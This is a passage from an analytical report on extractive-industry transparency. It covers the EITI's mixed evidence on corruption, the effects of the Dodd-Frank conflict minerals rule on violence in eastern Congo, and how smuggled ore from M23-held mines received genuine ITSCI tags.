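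In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a 2021 study for the national EITI committee found that Chinese investors had not built infrastructure they had promised in return for 68% of Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture. The government reopened the agreement in 2023, and a new deal in January 2024 raised the promised infrastructure from $3 billion to $7 billion over ten years. The EITI counts the difference as $4 billion in additional revenue. That is generous, because the investors had already fallen behind on their earlier promise to build, and a government renegotiating a mining deal has other sources of leverage. In Zambia, officials recovered at least $1 million in export taxes with the help of EITI data, a much smaller gain but one that is easier to verify.

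The EITI's largest findings were in Nigeria, where the gap between findings and action is also clearest. Fenton Villar cites nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties that EITI reporting uncovered there. Papyrakis and colleagues, repeating an example from the EITI's secretariat, put the recovered oil revenue at almost half a billion dollars. The two figures may not cover the same years, but if they are roughly comparable, Nigeria recovered about 5% of the missing money.

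Weak law can't explain the difference. Nigeria has had an EITI act since 2007, and a 2021 petroleum law requires public registers of licences and disclosure of beneficial owners. In August 2026, Validation assessors spent five days in the country. They praised Nigeria for publishing data faster and, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports, singled out a public hearing the National Assembly had held on the audits of the industry.

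Oke Epia's ThisDay column *Extractives* (2026), published the same week, took a bleaker view of the same parliament, arguing that disclosure is different from accountability and can even distract from it. Epia cited a long quarrel between the Senate and the national oil company over trillions of naira that the company had allegedly failed to account for. Four oil companies had also failed to appear before a Senate committee to answer questions about the audits for 2021, 2022 and 2023. The committee gave them a 48-hour ultimatum, but Epia doubted that anything would come of it, since reporters rarely follow up once such ultimatums expire.

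Both accounts can be right. Without the audits, the senators would have had no questions to ask, and many member countries don't get as far as a hearing. But the senators who read these reports have constitutional power to summon witnesses, and some witnesses still stayed away. At the EITI's Brussels conference in October, the government promised a progress update with measurable improvements by the end of 2027, according to ThisDay's *FG Recommits to EITI, Vows Tighter Oil Revenues Oversight* (2026).

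Azerbaijan's case shows how the EITI responded when a government attacked the people who were supposed to read the data. In 2009, Azerbaijan became the first country to reach full compliance with the standard. In 2014, the authorities jailed critics and froze the bank accounts of independent groups, including some that took part in the EITI. The Board downgraded Azerbaijan in 2015 and suspended it in March 2017. The government withdrew the next day, and the United States also withdrew later that year.

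Suspension damages a government's reputation and sometimes costs it money, because international lenders have made EITI membership a condition of their support. Suspension works best on countries that need those lenders. Azerbaijan had oil and gas income and chose to leave. Defenders of the Board can fairly reply that keeping Azerbaijan as a member in good standing would have weakened the standard everywhere else.

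### Why the studies disagree

Individual cases can't settle whether the EITI reduces corruption, because supporters can cite Ghana and critics can cite Azerbaijan. Researchers have therefore compared members with non-members, but they have reached opposite conclusions.

*Has the EITI been successful?*, the short version of a 2017 review by Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, published by the Norwegian research institute CMI, covers 50 evaluations and sorts the EITI's 11 goals into three groups. The EITI did best on its institutional goals, such as becoming a recognised brand and making transparency a global norm. It did fairly well on some operational goals, such as publishing reports on time, though there was little systematic evidence that the reports had stirred public debate. On development goals, such as reducing corruption and poverty, the evidence was thin. Members did attract more foreign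 investment and aid after joining, which fits some critics' charge that governments join to impress foreigners and change little else.

The most discouraging comparison is by Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016), who studied the first 16 countries to reach full compliance, using data from 1996 to 2014. According to the University of Sussex's *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds*, on most measures these countries did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. Sovacool and colleagues suggested that the EITI was held back by its narrow mandate, voluntary membership, resistance from some participants and reliance on a strong civil society.

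Papyrakis and colleagues found a benefit. They looked at yearly changes between 2002 and 2011 in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which then ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores for cleaner countries. Leaving aside the other terms, their simplest equation is:

change in score = −0.147 × M + 0.160 × M × E

Here M is the weight of mineral income in the economy, and E is 1 if a country has committed to the EITI and 0 otherwise. For a non-member the second term is zero, so the score falls by 0.147 × M each year, faster in countries that depend more on minerals. For a member the two terms nearly cancel, leaving a tiny gain of 0.013 × M. After Papyrakis and colleagues also accounted for income and growth, membership offset about three quarters of the decline. They call this a shielding effect. Members did not become corruption-free, but they avoided most of the deterioration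 that mineral wealth tends to bring.

The equation has no separate term for membership, so if members were improving for reasons unrelated to minerals, it would count part of that improvement as a protective effect of EITI. It also doesn't fully remove lasting differences between countries, a problem Papyrakis and colleagues left for later work with more years of data. When they measured mineral wealth per person instead of as a share of the economy, most of their estimates of EITI's effect were no longer statistically significant.

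Much of the conflict in the evidence comes from differences between the countries that join and those that don't. Fenton Villar compared 33 developing countries that had committed to the EITI by 2016 with 45 that had not. In 2002, before anyone had joined, the future members were poorer, received more aid and had worse corruption scores, with gaps of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Comparing levels of corruption will therefore make members look bad regardless of the EITI's effect, while comparing changes may make them look good, because countries that start near the bottom have more room to improve. *An analysis of the extractive industry transparency initiative implementation process* points out that few evaluations fully consider why some governments join and others don't.

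The choice of corruption index matters as much. The World Bank warns against comparing its widely used Control of Corruption index between years, because the scale changes annually, yet Sovacool and colleagues relied on it. Fenton Villar used the Bayesian Corruption Indicator instead, which draws on 17 surveys and keeps its scale constant. The indices' average scores for each country are closely correlated (above 0.9), but the correlation between their changes over time within a country is below 0.5. Careful researchers using different indices can therefore disagree about whether corruption fell in the same countries over the same years.

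Sovacool and colleagues also counted as a member any country that had joined before 2014. If the benefits build up slowly, a country that joined in 2013 would have gained almost nothing yet, and would lower the members' average even if countries that joined a decade earlier had benefited.

To deal with selection, Fenton Villar gave more weight to the non-members that were most like members in 2002 in income, aid, press freedom, conflict, initial corruption and several other factors. The study then compared how much each group's score had changed by 2016. Members improved significantly more, and the evidence was strongest for the 21 that had reached full compliance.

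This is a better comparison than the earlier ones, but it can only balance characteristics that somebody has measured. A new president determined to reduce corruption may join the EITI and prosecute thieves in the same year, and the index would improve even if the EITI had no effect. This concern is greatest for the fully compliant countries, since finishing the process takes the same determination. All these indices also measure perceptions of corruption across the whole public sector, so joining a well-known anti-corruption scheme could improve a country's reputation before it changes anything in the oil ministry. Zambian officials said they joined partly to correct misconceptions.

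Studies of single countries also give mixed results. They compare a country after it joins with a combination of non-members whose combined earlier record matches its own. Fenton Villar reports that perceived corruption improved in Zambia and marginally in Trinidad and Tobago, but did not improve in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru.

Recent research has turned from corruption to tax, which is easier to measure. When CMI published its review, nobody had tested whether the EITI increases the share of resource revenue that reaches the government. The EITI's secretariat has now compiled 260 academic studies published since 2011. About a fifth concern revenue directly or indirectly, and 32 of those appeared in 2024 and 2025. They link membership to higher tax collection outside the extractive sector and, in some countries, to more foreign investment. The effects are modest and strongest where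 institutions were already fairly sound, so the countries whose secrecy first prompted the campaign are likely to gain the least from joining.

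## Did the conflict minerals rules cut the money reaching armed groups?

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) collect fees from miners and traders that neither the payment laws nor the EITI can reach. American legislators tried to cut off that money through the companies that buy the metal. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires listed companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to ask where the metal came from and publish what they find. According to the SEC, Congress expected that reducing armed groups' income from minerals would put pressure on them to stop fighting.

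The rules probably reduced what armed groups earned from tin, tantalum and tungsten, at least for some years. They did little to reduce earnings from gold, and most researchers who looked for a fall in violence found either no change or an increase.

### From a hearing aid to Form SD

The SEC adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first reported under it in 2014. The rule applies only if a company's product needs one of the four metals to work, or if the factory needs the metal to make it. It covers a New York-listed maker of hearing aids, because hearing aids have tin in their solder and tantalum in their capacitors. The duty is the same if another firm assembles the hearing aids under contract.

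The company then makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC lets companies choose their method, provided they design the inquiry sensibly and carry it out in good faith, and nearly all send questionnaires to their suppliers. The company can stop there if the answers give it no reason to think the metal came from the DRC or one of its nine neighbours, or if the metal came from scrap. It describes the inquiry and the result in a short document called Form SD, which it files with the SEC and posts on its website.

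If the metal may have come from one of those ten countries, the company must carry out due diligence on the metal's source and chain of custody and file a longer conflict minerals report on what it did. The law still does not forbid the company to buy metal that funded an armed group. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes the real threat to companies as brand damage from public naming and shaming.

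The later stages have weakened since 2012. At first, companies also had to say which products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement violated companies' right to free speech. The SEC's staff then advised that only companies choosing to call a product conflict free needed an independent audit of their due diligence. In 2017 the staff added that it would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence stage. That was still the position for reports on 2025, according to the law firm Skadden's client briefing *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). The SEC's commissioners could overrule their staff and enforce the full rule.

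Nearly all companies that carry out due diligence follow guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. It has five steps:

1. Set up strong management systems inside the company.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Design and carry out a strategy to deal with those risks.
4. Have independent auditors check the due diligence of smelters and refiners.
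5. Report on all of this every year.

The process depends heavily on the fourth step, because a maker of hearing aids cannot inspect mines in the DRC. There are so few smelters that checking them covers most of the trade.

The European Union's 2017 regulation, which took full effect in January 2021, builds on the same guidance but applies to businesses that import the four metals or their ores into the EU above set volumes. These importers must carry out due diligence covering conflict-affected areas anywhere in the world, whereas the American rule mainly requires disclosure. A tin importer may be only a step or two from the smelter, so it has a better chance than a hearing aid maker of learning where the ore came from. But the regulation does not cover metal inside finished goods, so a phone assembled in Asia can enter the EU without anyone in the EU having to trace its tin.

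### What companies learned about their own metal

The Dodd-Frank Act also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to assess whether the American rule worked. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) was the last of these assessments. Companies made 1,017 filings in 2023, down from 1,321 in 2014, and GAO read a random sample of 100. Percentages based on that sample have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

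An estimated 63% of companies reached a preliminary finding on origin after the first inquiry, up from 49% in 2015. These were the 47% of companies whose metal may have come from the DRC or its neighbours, the 15% whose metal had not, and the 1% that used only scrap.

About 94% of the companies that filed then carried out due diligence. Of those, 62% (about 58% of all filers) still could not determine whether their metal came from the region, 33% concluded that it may have, and none ruled it out.

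The share without an answer was higher after due diligence than after the first inquiry, when it was 33%, probably because the first inquiry requires less evidence. A supplier's statement that some of its products contain Congolese tantalum is reason enough to investigate, but it does not establish whether the parts in a particular hearing aid do.

The law was meant to reveal whether companies' purchases had financed armed groups. Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence gave an answer, and all of them said their minerals had not, so investors who wanted to avoid companies that fund militias would have found none in the sample. The previous year's results were similar. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) found that 51% of companies filing in 2022 made a preliminary finding, and that 53% of those doing due diligence could not name the origin of their minerals. Sampling error could account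 for the differences between the two years.

Much of the difficulty lies in the supplier questionnaires. A company may depend on about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and those who know where the ore came from are at the far end of the chain. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% did not get replies from all of them. In the whole sample, 43% complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list the sources for everything they sell, whatever the customer bought, and some distributors refuse to answer because they do not manufacture anything. Smelters know their sources but often treat them as a commercial secret. Auditors have responded by publishing a combined list of countries for all the smelters they check, but a company cannot tell from this list where its own metal came from.

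Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. In a letter urging President Trump to end or loosen the rule, the chairman and vice-chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) put it at $709 million and six million staff hours. They took those figures from a 2015 newspaper article, so the estimate covers at most the first two rounds of filing. That is about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, compared with the British estimate of about $300,000 per company for payment reports. RealClearWorld's opinion article *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025) puts total spending on compliance in the billions.

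### The buyers who left and the miners who stayed

Many buyers never tried to trace their metal back to a Congolese mine, because they could avoid the paperwork by buying elsewhere. The DRC supplied only a tiny share of the world's gold, tin and tungsten, and about 15% of its tantalum ore. In 2011 two electronics industry groups, whose members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals did not fund conflict in the DRC. As Stoop and colleagues report, the Malaysia Smelting Corporation then stopped buying minerals from the country. It had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin.

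The Congolese government had already gone further. In September 2010, less than two months after Dodd-Frank became law, President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining, in which people dig with simple tools, across three eastern provinces. The official purpose of the ban, which lasted until March 2011, was to deal with conflict minerals. Some scholars argue that the government really wanted to control unregistered miners, many of whom were digging on land it had promised to industrial companies.

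Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts) fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain part of the fall, so Parker and Vadheim (2017) also looked at satellite images in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*. Forest clearance slowed around 3T mines but not around gold mines, which suggests that 3T mining itself had slowed. Some trade survived because Chinese buyers outside the reach of the American law kept buying at a very large discount. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one.

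Much of the harm fell on miners. Up to 16% of the DRC's population depends on artisanal mining, and Stoop and colleagues say researchers generally agree that the slowdown immediately hurt miners and the businesses around them. In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, Bloem (2023) found that the number of workers fell by between 42% and 51% at the 3T mines that the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited between 2009 and 2017. The institute maps the region's mines, and most studies of the law depend on its data.

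The fall in jobs does not show how many miners found other work, though legitimate jobs outside mining are scarce in eastern Congo. The House Financial Services Committee letter cites a Washington Post report that the law had pushed millions of miners and their families deeper into poverty. The newspaper's interviews and visits to four mining areas are good evidence of hardship but a poor basis for a figure in the millions. In a 2014 open letter, some 70 academics and other experts, many of them Congolese, wrote that some miners had joined militias because they had no other quick way to earn cash. The law's supporters acknowledged the hardship but presented it as necessary to weaken armed groups.

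### Why armed groups moved to gold

Parker and Vadheim explain what happened next with an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Roving bandits take everything and move on, while stationary bandits, who intend to stay, take a regular share and protect the miners who pay it, because miners could not keep paying if they were ruined.

A militia at a tin mine can behave like a stationary bandit, charging diggers a daily fee for access and "security" and charging traders every month. United Nations investigators reported in 2023 that such fees brought armed groups at least $15,000 to $20,000 a month in part of North Kivu province. When the buyers leave, the diggers cannot pay, and the militia no longer gains by protecting them. It can then loot nearby villages or fight another group for a mine that still makes money.

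Gold mines still made money. Gold is worth far more than tin by weight, so smugglers can easily hide a valuable load. Miners can melt gold and separate it from the surrounding rock. 3T ores have to go through a smelter, and they leave the mine mixed with rock that can help identify their origin. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC's rule does not apply.

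The DRC's own taxes and fees make smuggling more attractive. The NGO IMPACT estimated in 2021 that exporting artisanal gold legally cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. Uganda abolished its gold royalty in 2017 to draw more gold to the country's largest refinery. The US Agency for International Development estimates that the illicit trade in Congolese gold generates more than $1 billion a year.

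This is leakage, the movement of a harmful activity to places, goods or buyers that a rule does not cover. Section 1502 names gold, but it does not apply to the people who buy most of the DRC's gold. A rule on AI chips that covers only some models or buyers risks the same leakage.

### Measuring the violence

Researchers have tested this account by comparing parts of eastern Congo the law was likely to affect with parts it was not. Parker and Vadheim used the locations of 659 mines and records of local conflict from 2004 to 2012. They found that looting of civilians became at least 143% more likely after the law, and that battles shifted from 3T areas towards gold areas.

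The earlier study's sample may have favoured easily reached mines, which buyers' decisions were more likely to affect than remote ones. Stoop and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%, compared with the years before the law. The effect had lasted five years, so it was more than a brief disruption while buyers reorganised.

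Comparing affected and unaffected territories inside the DRC would understate the law's harm if it drove armed groups from affected territories into unaffected ones, because violence would then rise in both. Bloem therefore estimated the law's effect on conflict across the DRC and all its neighbours, and found no evidence of a reduction. In the DRC itself, the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016.

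GAO extended the comparison to 2022. Its analysts divided eastern Congo into 90 territories and cities and recorded whether each had any battle, explosion or attack on civilians in each month from July 2004. They counted a place as affected if Kabila's ban covered it or if it had a mine in the conflict zones on a 2011 State Department map. After allowing for metal prices, rainfall, recent and nearby violence, and anything that hit the whole region at once, they estimated how much more likely violence became in affected places after July 2010:

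extra chance of violence in a month = a + b × G + c × T

The analysts could not distinguish the law's general effect, or its effect through 3T mines, from zero at the 5% level. They estimated that the law raised the chance of violence in a given month by about 0.13 percentage points for each gold mine in an affected territory. Affected territories with gold had about 75 gold mines on average, so the estimated increase there was about 10 percentage points, from about 14% of months before the law to about 24%. GAO reports this as a 69% increase, with a range of 43% to 95%.

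The result held when the analysts ended the data in 2016 and when they used only mines that researchers had visited before 2011. But when they counted violent events instead of recording whether any had occurred, the gold effect disappeared in one version of the test. The evidence that violence spread to more places and months is therefore stronger than the evidence that the number of violent events rose.

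| Study | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Looting at least 143% more likely; battles moved towards gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | With an average number of gold mines: battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% |
| Bloem | To 2016 | Conflict roughly twice as likely in the DRC; no reduction across the region |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | With an average number of gold mines: violence 69% more likely in a given month; no reliable change from 3T mines |

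For eight neighbouring countries, the auditors used synthetic control, the method used in the single-country studies of the EITI. They matched each country with a blend of other poor countries on past violence, income, ethnic diversity and dependence on natural resources, then measured the gap in violence between the two after July 2010. To see whether these gaps were unusual, they repeated the comparison for each of the other poor countries as if the law had applied there. The gaps for the DRC's neighbours were not unusual, so the rule probably had no effect on violence in those countries.

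### The dispute over 2010 and 2014

The SEC objected to much of this in GAO's draft. It argued that the auditors were blaming its 2012 rule for things that followed the 2010 act. It called the statistical work flawed and said the auditors inferred causes without good grounds, cited studies selectively and said too little about the weaknesses of their data on violence.

GAO replied that companies and governments began responding as soon as the act passed, so a later starting date would miss much of the effect. It softened its language, however, and now says the rule was associated with the spread of violence. On the data, it pointed to a study of villagers' memories of conflict. The main database closely matched those memories for 2008 and 2009 but recorded too little violence for 2010 and 2011. If the database missed more violence after the act than before, the true increase would be larger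 than the estimate.

The SEC's objection is strongest on Kabila's mining ban. GAO treats the ban as a response to Dodd-Frank and so as part of the law's effect. But if Kabila's government also wanted to clear miners off industrial land, some of the lost work and the violence that followed came from its own policy. The M23 rebellion also complicates the analysis, which counts all of North Kivu as affected. M23 rebels captured the province's capital in 2012. Ending the data in 2016 does not exclude that war, but the war would distort the gold result only if it hit gold-rich territories harder than others.

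The main contrary finding comes from *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov, Han and Park, 2024), which used data from 2010 to 2019 and took 2014, when companies first filed, as the starting point. After that date, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of 3T mines and more likely in territories with an average number of gold mines. Another of their analyses, covering the DRC and its neighbours, linked the rule to a fall in conflict overall. GAO set that result aside because the analysis did not separate the DRC from its neighbours and had no data from before the act.

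Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, make the same criticism. They found that violence spread across gold territories through 2022, with no measurable effect in 3T territories. All four had worked on the 2024 audit and used much the same data and method, so their paper expands on the audit's results but does not independently check them. They also point out that a local monitoring group launched in 2017 was the only source for 38% of recorded events in 2018, up from 6% the year before. This could have inflated the violence that Baik and colleagues recorded, but it cannot easily explain the fall they found around 3T mines, because better monitoring should make recorded violence rise.

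Both results may be right. If violence around tin mines rose while buyers stayed away and eased once some of them returned with tracing schemes in place, a study that begins in 2010 would show a fall from 2014, while one that begins in 2004 might show little change across the whole period. No one has shown that this happened. A legislature deciding whether to pass a similar law should count the disruption at the start, while one deciding whether to keep an existing law should give more weight to the years since companies began to report. The studies agree about gold whichever start date they use.

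### The case for the rules

Defenders of the rules can point to lower interference at mines for tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts) than at gold mines. The International Peace Information Service visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between January 2021 and April 2023 and found that armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 35% of the 3T mines and 55% of the gold mines. A 2017 State Department cable credited due diligence and tracing schemes with reducing armed groups' presence and crime around 3T mines. UN investigators reported that armed groups had fewer chances to profit from the 3Ts as these schemes spread. A 2020 study of mining communities found that households in areas with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel any safer.

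This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the rules cut armed groups' income, but none of these sources measured that income. Gold attracts armed groups more than tin does, with or without a disclosure rule, so the gap between 35% and 55% is not all due to the law. Some 3T mines also became safer when industrial companies took them over and brought in guards, soldiers and mining police. The gains were not permanent. In December 2023 UN investigators reported that due diligence on the 3Ts had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and by June 2024 they found M23 and other armed groups controlling the trade there. Smugglers had also used the tags from tracing schemes to pass off illicit ore as clean.

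Defenders have better evidence that the law changed how companies buy. In 2023, six years after the SEC's staff said it would not pursue companies that skipped due diligence, an estimated 94% of filers still carried it out. Industry representatives told GAO that some continue because of pressure from customers and fear of losing business. In 2023, 42 companies also reported on cobalt, which the law does not cover. Some companies have removed smelters that fail audits from their supply chains, though this is slow when the smelter is several tiers away. One organisation that traces minerals in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi logged 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year, from faulty paperwork to attacks by armed groups, and classed 159 of them as highly serious. These records give buyers information they can act on, which the filings rarely do.

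The remaining argument is that no disclosure law could achieve what Congress wanted from the rule. Experts told GAO they would not expect the rule to reduce violence much on its own. Minerals help sustain the fighting in eastern Congo, but land disputes, ethnic tension, weak government and the involvement of neighbouring states also contribute to it. Armed groups have other income too. M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through a single crossing on the Ugandan border, more than the low-end estimate for mining fees in part of North Kivu. According to the State Department, M23 would fail without Rwanda's support, which companies' Form SD filings do not affect.

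Critics judge the law more harshly on the same facts. The experts who signed the 2014 open letter said the campaign for the law had misunderstood the link between minerals and conflict. They argue that if minerals were never the main cause, campaigners should not have asked miners to make sacrifices for a peace that cutting off the trade could not bring. Congolese officials have viewed the law more favorably. In 2017 the country's mines minister warned that suspending it would encourage armed groups in the long run, and officials in Kinshasa later told GAO that they appreciated the attention it had drawn to the conflict.

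In principle the benefits could still come later. Armed groups that lose mineral income might eventually run short of weapons and recruits, which would let the state restore order. Stoop and colleagues doubt this would help miners much, because the Congolese state also preys on them. The International Peace Information Service has found that army units interfere in mining more often than any other armed actor in the region.

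## How did illicit minerals get tagged and certified as clean?

The tags on smuggled ore were usually genuine. Somebody attached a real tag to a sack from the wrong mine, and the traders, smelters and electronics companies further along the supply chain had no independent way to find out.

Two industry schemes do much of the checking for companies that report under the conflict minerals rules. The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) tags sacks of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore in the DRC and neighbouring countries. A tin industry association launched it in 2009, and a tantalum association joined later. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an association of more than 400 companies in electronics, cars, jewellery and other industries, audits smelters. In a 2018 assessment, the OECD judged ITSCI's written standard fully in line with its own guidance, so the failures that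 investigators describe lie mostly in how people applied the standard.

### A sack of ore from the pit to the furnace

A 50-kilogram sack of coltan, the ore of tantalum, contains 15 kilograms of tantalum oxide if the oxide makes up 30% of its weight. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) gives an average price of $180 per kilogram of oxide for November 2025, so the sack is worth about $2,700 on the world market.

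At a Congolese mine, an agent of SAEMAPE, the state service for small-scale mining, seals each sack of ore with a numbered tag and writes the number, weight and mine in a logbook. Pact, an American non-profit that runs ITSCI's field operations, supplies the tags and makes its own visits. The state pays the agent, often very little. According to Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), agents in one part of South Kivu received $50 to $100 a month. A false entry at this stage records a genuine tag number and a correct weight but the wrong mine. Agents have plenty of chances to make one, because many are absent when the ore is mined. The International Peace Information Service found in 2020 that SAEMAPE staff came less than once a month to almost 40% of the ITSCI mines it surveyed.

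The sack then goes to a trading centre, where the trader may break the seal to wash and sort the ore. An official from another state agency, the Mining Division, reseals it with a trader tag. Washing should make the sack lighter, but some sacks came out heavier, and three people told Global Witness that traders had probably added ore they had paid no tax on.

An exporter buys the sack, and a state body certifies the shipment's origin and chain of custody. Any error in the logbook carries over to the certificate. In Rwanda, the mines board both oversees tagging and issues the certificates. The treasury collects a 5% tax on mineral exports, so the government that employs the checkers earns more when more ore passes their checks.

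ITSCI's *Full Participation* explains that ITSCI charges a levy based on the ore's weight and metal content, typically collected from the international trader who buys from the exporter. According to ITSCI's *Our Governance and Finance*, mines, traders and smelters provide 80% or more of its funding, while companies that use the metal provide under 1%. Global Witness argues that this gives ITSCI a reason to tag as much as possible. ITSCI replies that it runs at cost, carries any surplus into the next year and gives its field staff no financial stake in the tonnage. This answers the concern about profit, but ITSCI still loses part of its budget when it suspends a large exporter.

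At the smelter, workers break the seals and remove impurities with heat and acid. Ore from many mines ends up in the same batch of metal, so the smelter is the last place where anyone can connect metal to a mine. This is partly why it is a pinch point. An auditor working under RMI's programme reviews the smelter's records. Smelters normally pay for these audits, although industry funds have covered some first ones. A false entry is hard to spot because the records may describe every purchase accurately except for the name of the mine.

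### Two tonnes of ore and ten tonnes of tags

ITSCI's main protection against false entries is a plausibility check, which compares the tags issued for a mine with the mine's baseline, an estimate of what it can produce.

At a hypothetical mine called Tembo, 80 people each dig a kilogram of ore a day for 25 days a month. The mine can produce 2 tonnes a month, or 40 sacks of 50 kg. Last month's logbook lists 200 tagged sacks, or 10 tonnes. At least 160 of those sacks, or 80%, must have come from somewhere else.

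Anyone with both figures can do this calculation, but few people have both. The state agent at Tembo has the logbook but not the baseline, because ITSCI does not give its baselines to officials. ITSCI told Global Witness that it withholds them because, when it shared them, reported output tended to rise to whatever people thought was the maximum. A journalist can count the diggers but can't see the logbook.

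The smelter's auditor is in a worse position than either. Suppose five smelters each bought 2 tonnes of Tembo's tagged ore. Each auditor would find a purchase within what the mine can produce, and all five smelters would pass. The purchases add up to 10 tonnes, but smelters and their auditors usually don't know what other smelters have bought from the same mine.

ITSCI has both figures, so the check depends on its baseline being right. If its staff have recorded Tembo as a 10-tonne mine, by mistake or for a bribe, the mine will pass the check every month. At three mines near Rubaya, in North Kivu, ITSCI's baselines for 2020 were more than ten times the estimates that United Nations investigators published. ITSCI said it had no reason to think its figures were inaccurate.

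Publishing tags and baselines for each mine would let officials, rival firms and local groups challenge both. Global Witness has asked for mine-level production figures since 2022. ITSCI (2026) refuses, arguing that the OECD guidance protects commercially confidential information.

A second tagging scheme makes the problem worse. If Tembo gets tags for 2 tonnes from each of two schemes, neither scheme's records will show anything wrong. ITSCI recognised this danger in 2025 and stopped supplying tags to several mining companies that had begun using more than one scheme, until they agreed to satisfactory controls.

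### Abandoned mines in the logbooks

Over six months in 2021, Global Witness researchers worked in more than ten mining areas of North and South Kivu. They interviewed over 90 people, studied dozens of videos and compared the results with UN and other investigations. For two trading centres in South Kivu, they also compared government records of tagged ore with production estimates from officials and industry experts.

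| January to March 2021 | Tagged | Estimated output | Largest share that could be genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nzibira, seven approved mines | 82.9 tonnes | 16.1 tonnes | 19% |
| of which Chembeke mine | 22.8 tonnes | 0.35 tonnes | 2% |
| Lubuhu, two approved mines | 29.9 tonnes | 2.0 tonnes | 7% |

Researchers who visited the Chembeke mine in early 2021 found it abandoned. A trader at Lubuhu described declaring 1.5 tonnes from another mine, Lukoma, under the name of an approved mine that everybody knew had been idle for a year. The militia that controlled Lukoma until May 2021 charged traders about $5 per 50 kilograms of tin ore and gave them receipts. One interviewee said officials often saw these receipts and tagged the sacks anyway.

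Some officials had a motive besides money for tagging illicit ore. Ore they rejected would probably cross into Rwanda and get a tag there, so Congo would lose the revenue and the ore would reach the market anyway. Traders and even some civil society groups shared this view, and one trader called the practice patriotic.

ITSCI (2022) rejected the comparison. It said Global Witness had compared the tonnage from about 25 ITSCI mines around Nzibira with the output of only seven, and that every official approval of a mine had expired anyway. It also said it had recorded far less ore at Lubuhu than the report claimed, but it did not publish its own tonnage. The first objection would explain a gap between a trading centre's total and seven mines' output, but it explains less about Chembeke, because the government's figures attributed 22.8 tonnes to that mine by name.

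Global Witness's production estimates are rough and come from unnamed sources, but they would have to be too low by a factor of five at Nzibira and fifteen at Lubuhu for the tags to be genuine. The figures don't measure how much of the extra ore paid for weapons, and Global Witness cautions that many unapproved mines have no link to armed groups.

ITSCI also pointed to its incident reports, which members and the public can read. In 2021 it recorded 1,325 incidents, of which 876 concerned the chain of custody. Global Witness had drawn on these reports, but argued that ITSCI often understated the worst cases. It cited a 2016 study in which a consultant estimated output around Nzibira at no more than 1.2 tonnes a month, while officials were tagging about 40. The consultant concluded that ITSCI's field staff knew about the discrepancy and were helping to hide it. ITSCI's public report left out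 its own agents' involvement and gave the incident a middle rating. ITSCI and Pact denied commissioning the study, although Global Witness's copy carries ITSCI's logo.

### Coltan from Rubaya under M23

The mines around Rubaya produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. ITSCI stopped tagging there in December 2023 as fighting spread, and the Rwandan-backed M23 rebels had captured the mines by April 2024. SMM's *DRC Situation Under Scrutiny* reports that the Congolese government has since banned mining and exports at listed sites in the conflict area. Ore from Rubaya can therefore reach a law-abiding buyer only if someone disguises its origin.

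UN investigators estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of Rubaya coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024. They called it the largest contamination of mineral supply chains in the region in a decade. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (Global Witness, 2026) cites a trader who said that M23 charged $4 a kilogram and the Rwandan government $3. At $4 a kilogram, M23 would collect $200 on a 50 kg sack and $480,000 on 120 tonnes. The UN's estimate of M23's income at Rubaya is higher, at $800,000 a month, and includes taxes on production as well as trade.

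Global Witness spent a year on this second investigation, interviewing more than 70 people and combining several sets of customs data. Seven companies accounted for almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan exports between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought ore from Rubaya, based mostly on traders who said they had sold it to them. One of the five, Sunrise Metal Company, offered to buy ore from a researcher posing as a Rubaya trader and to help with the border crossing. None of the five answered the latest allegations, though one, African Panther Resources, had earlier denied buying conflict coltan.

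Four smugglers said ore they sold to ITSCI members got ITSCI tags. In at least two cases the buyer attached the tags, a job reserved for government officials. Another smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. ITSCI disputes this and says it distributes tags every two weeks after checking what each mine can plausibly produce. It also complains that Global Witness did not connect any particular shipment to conflict finance.

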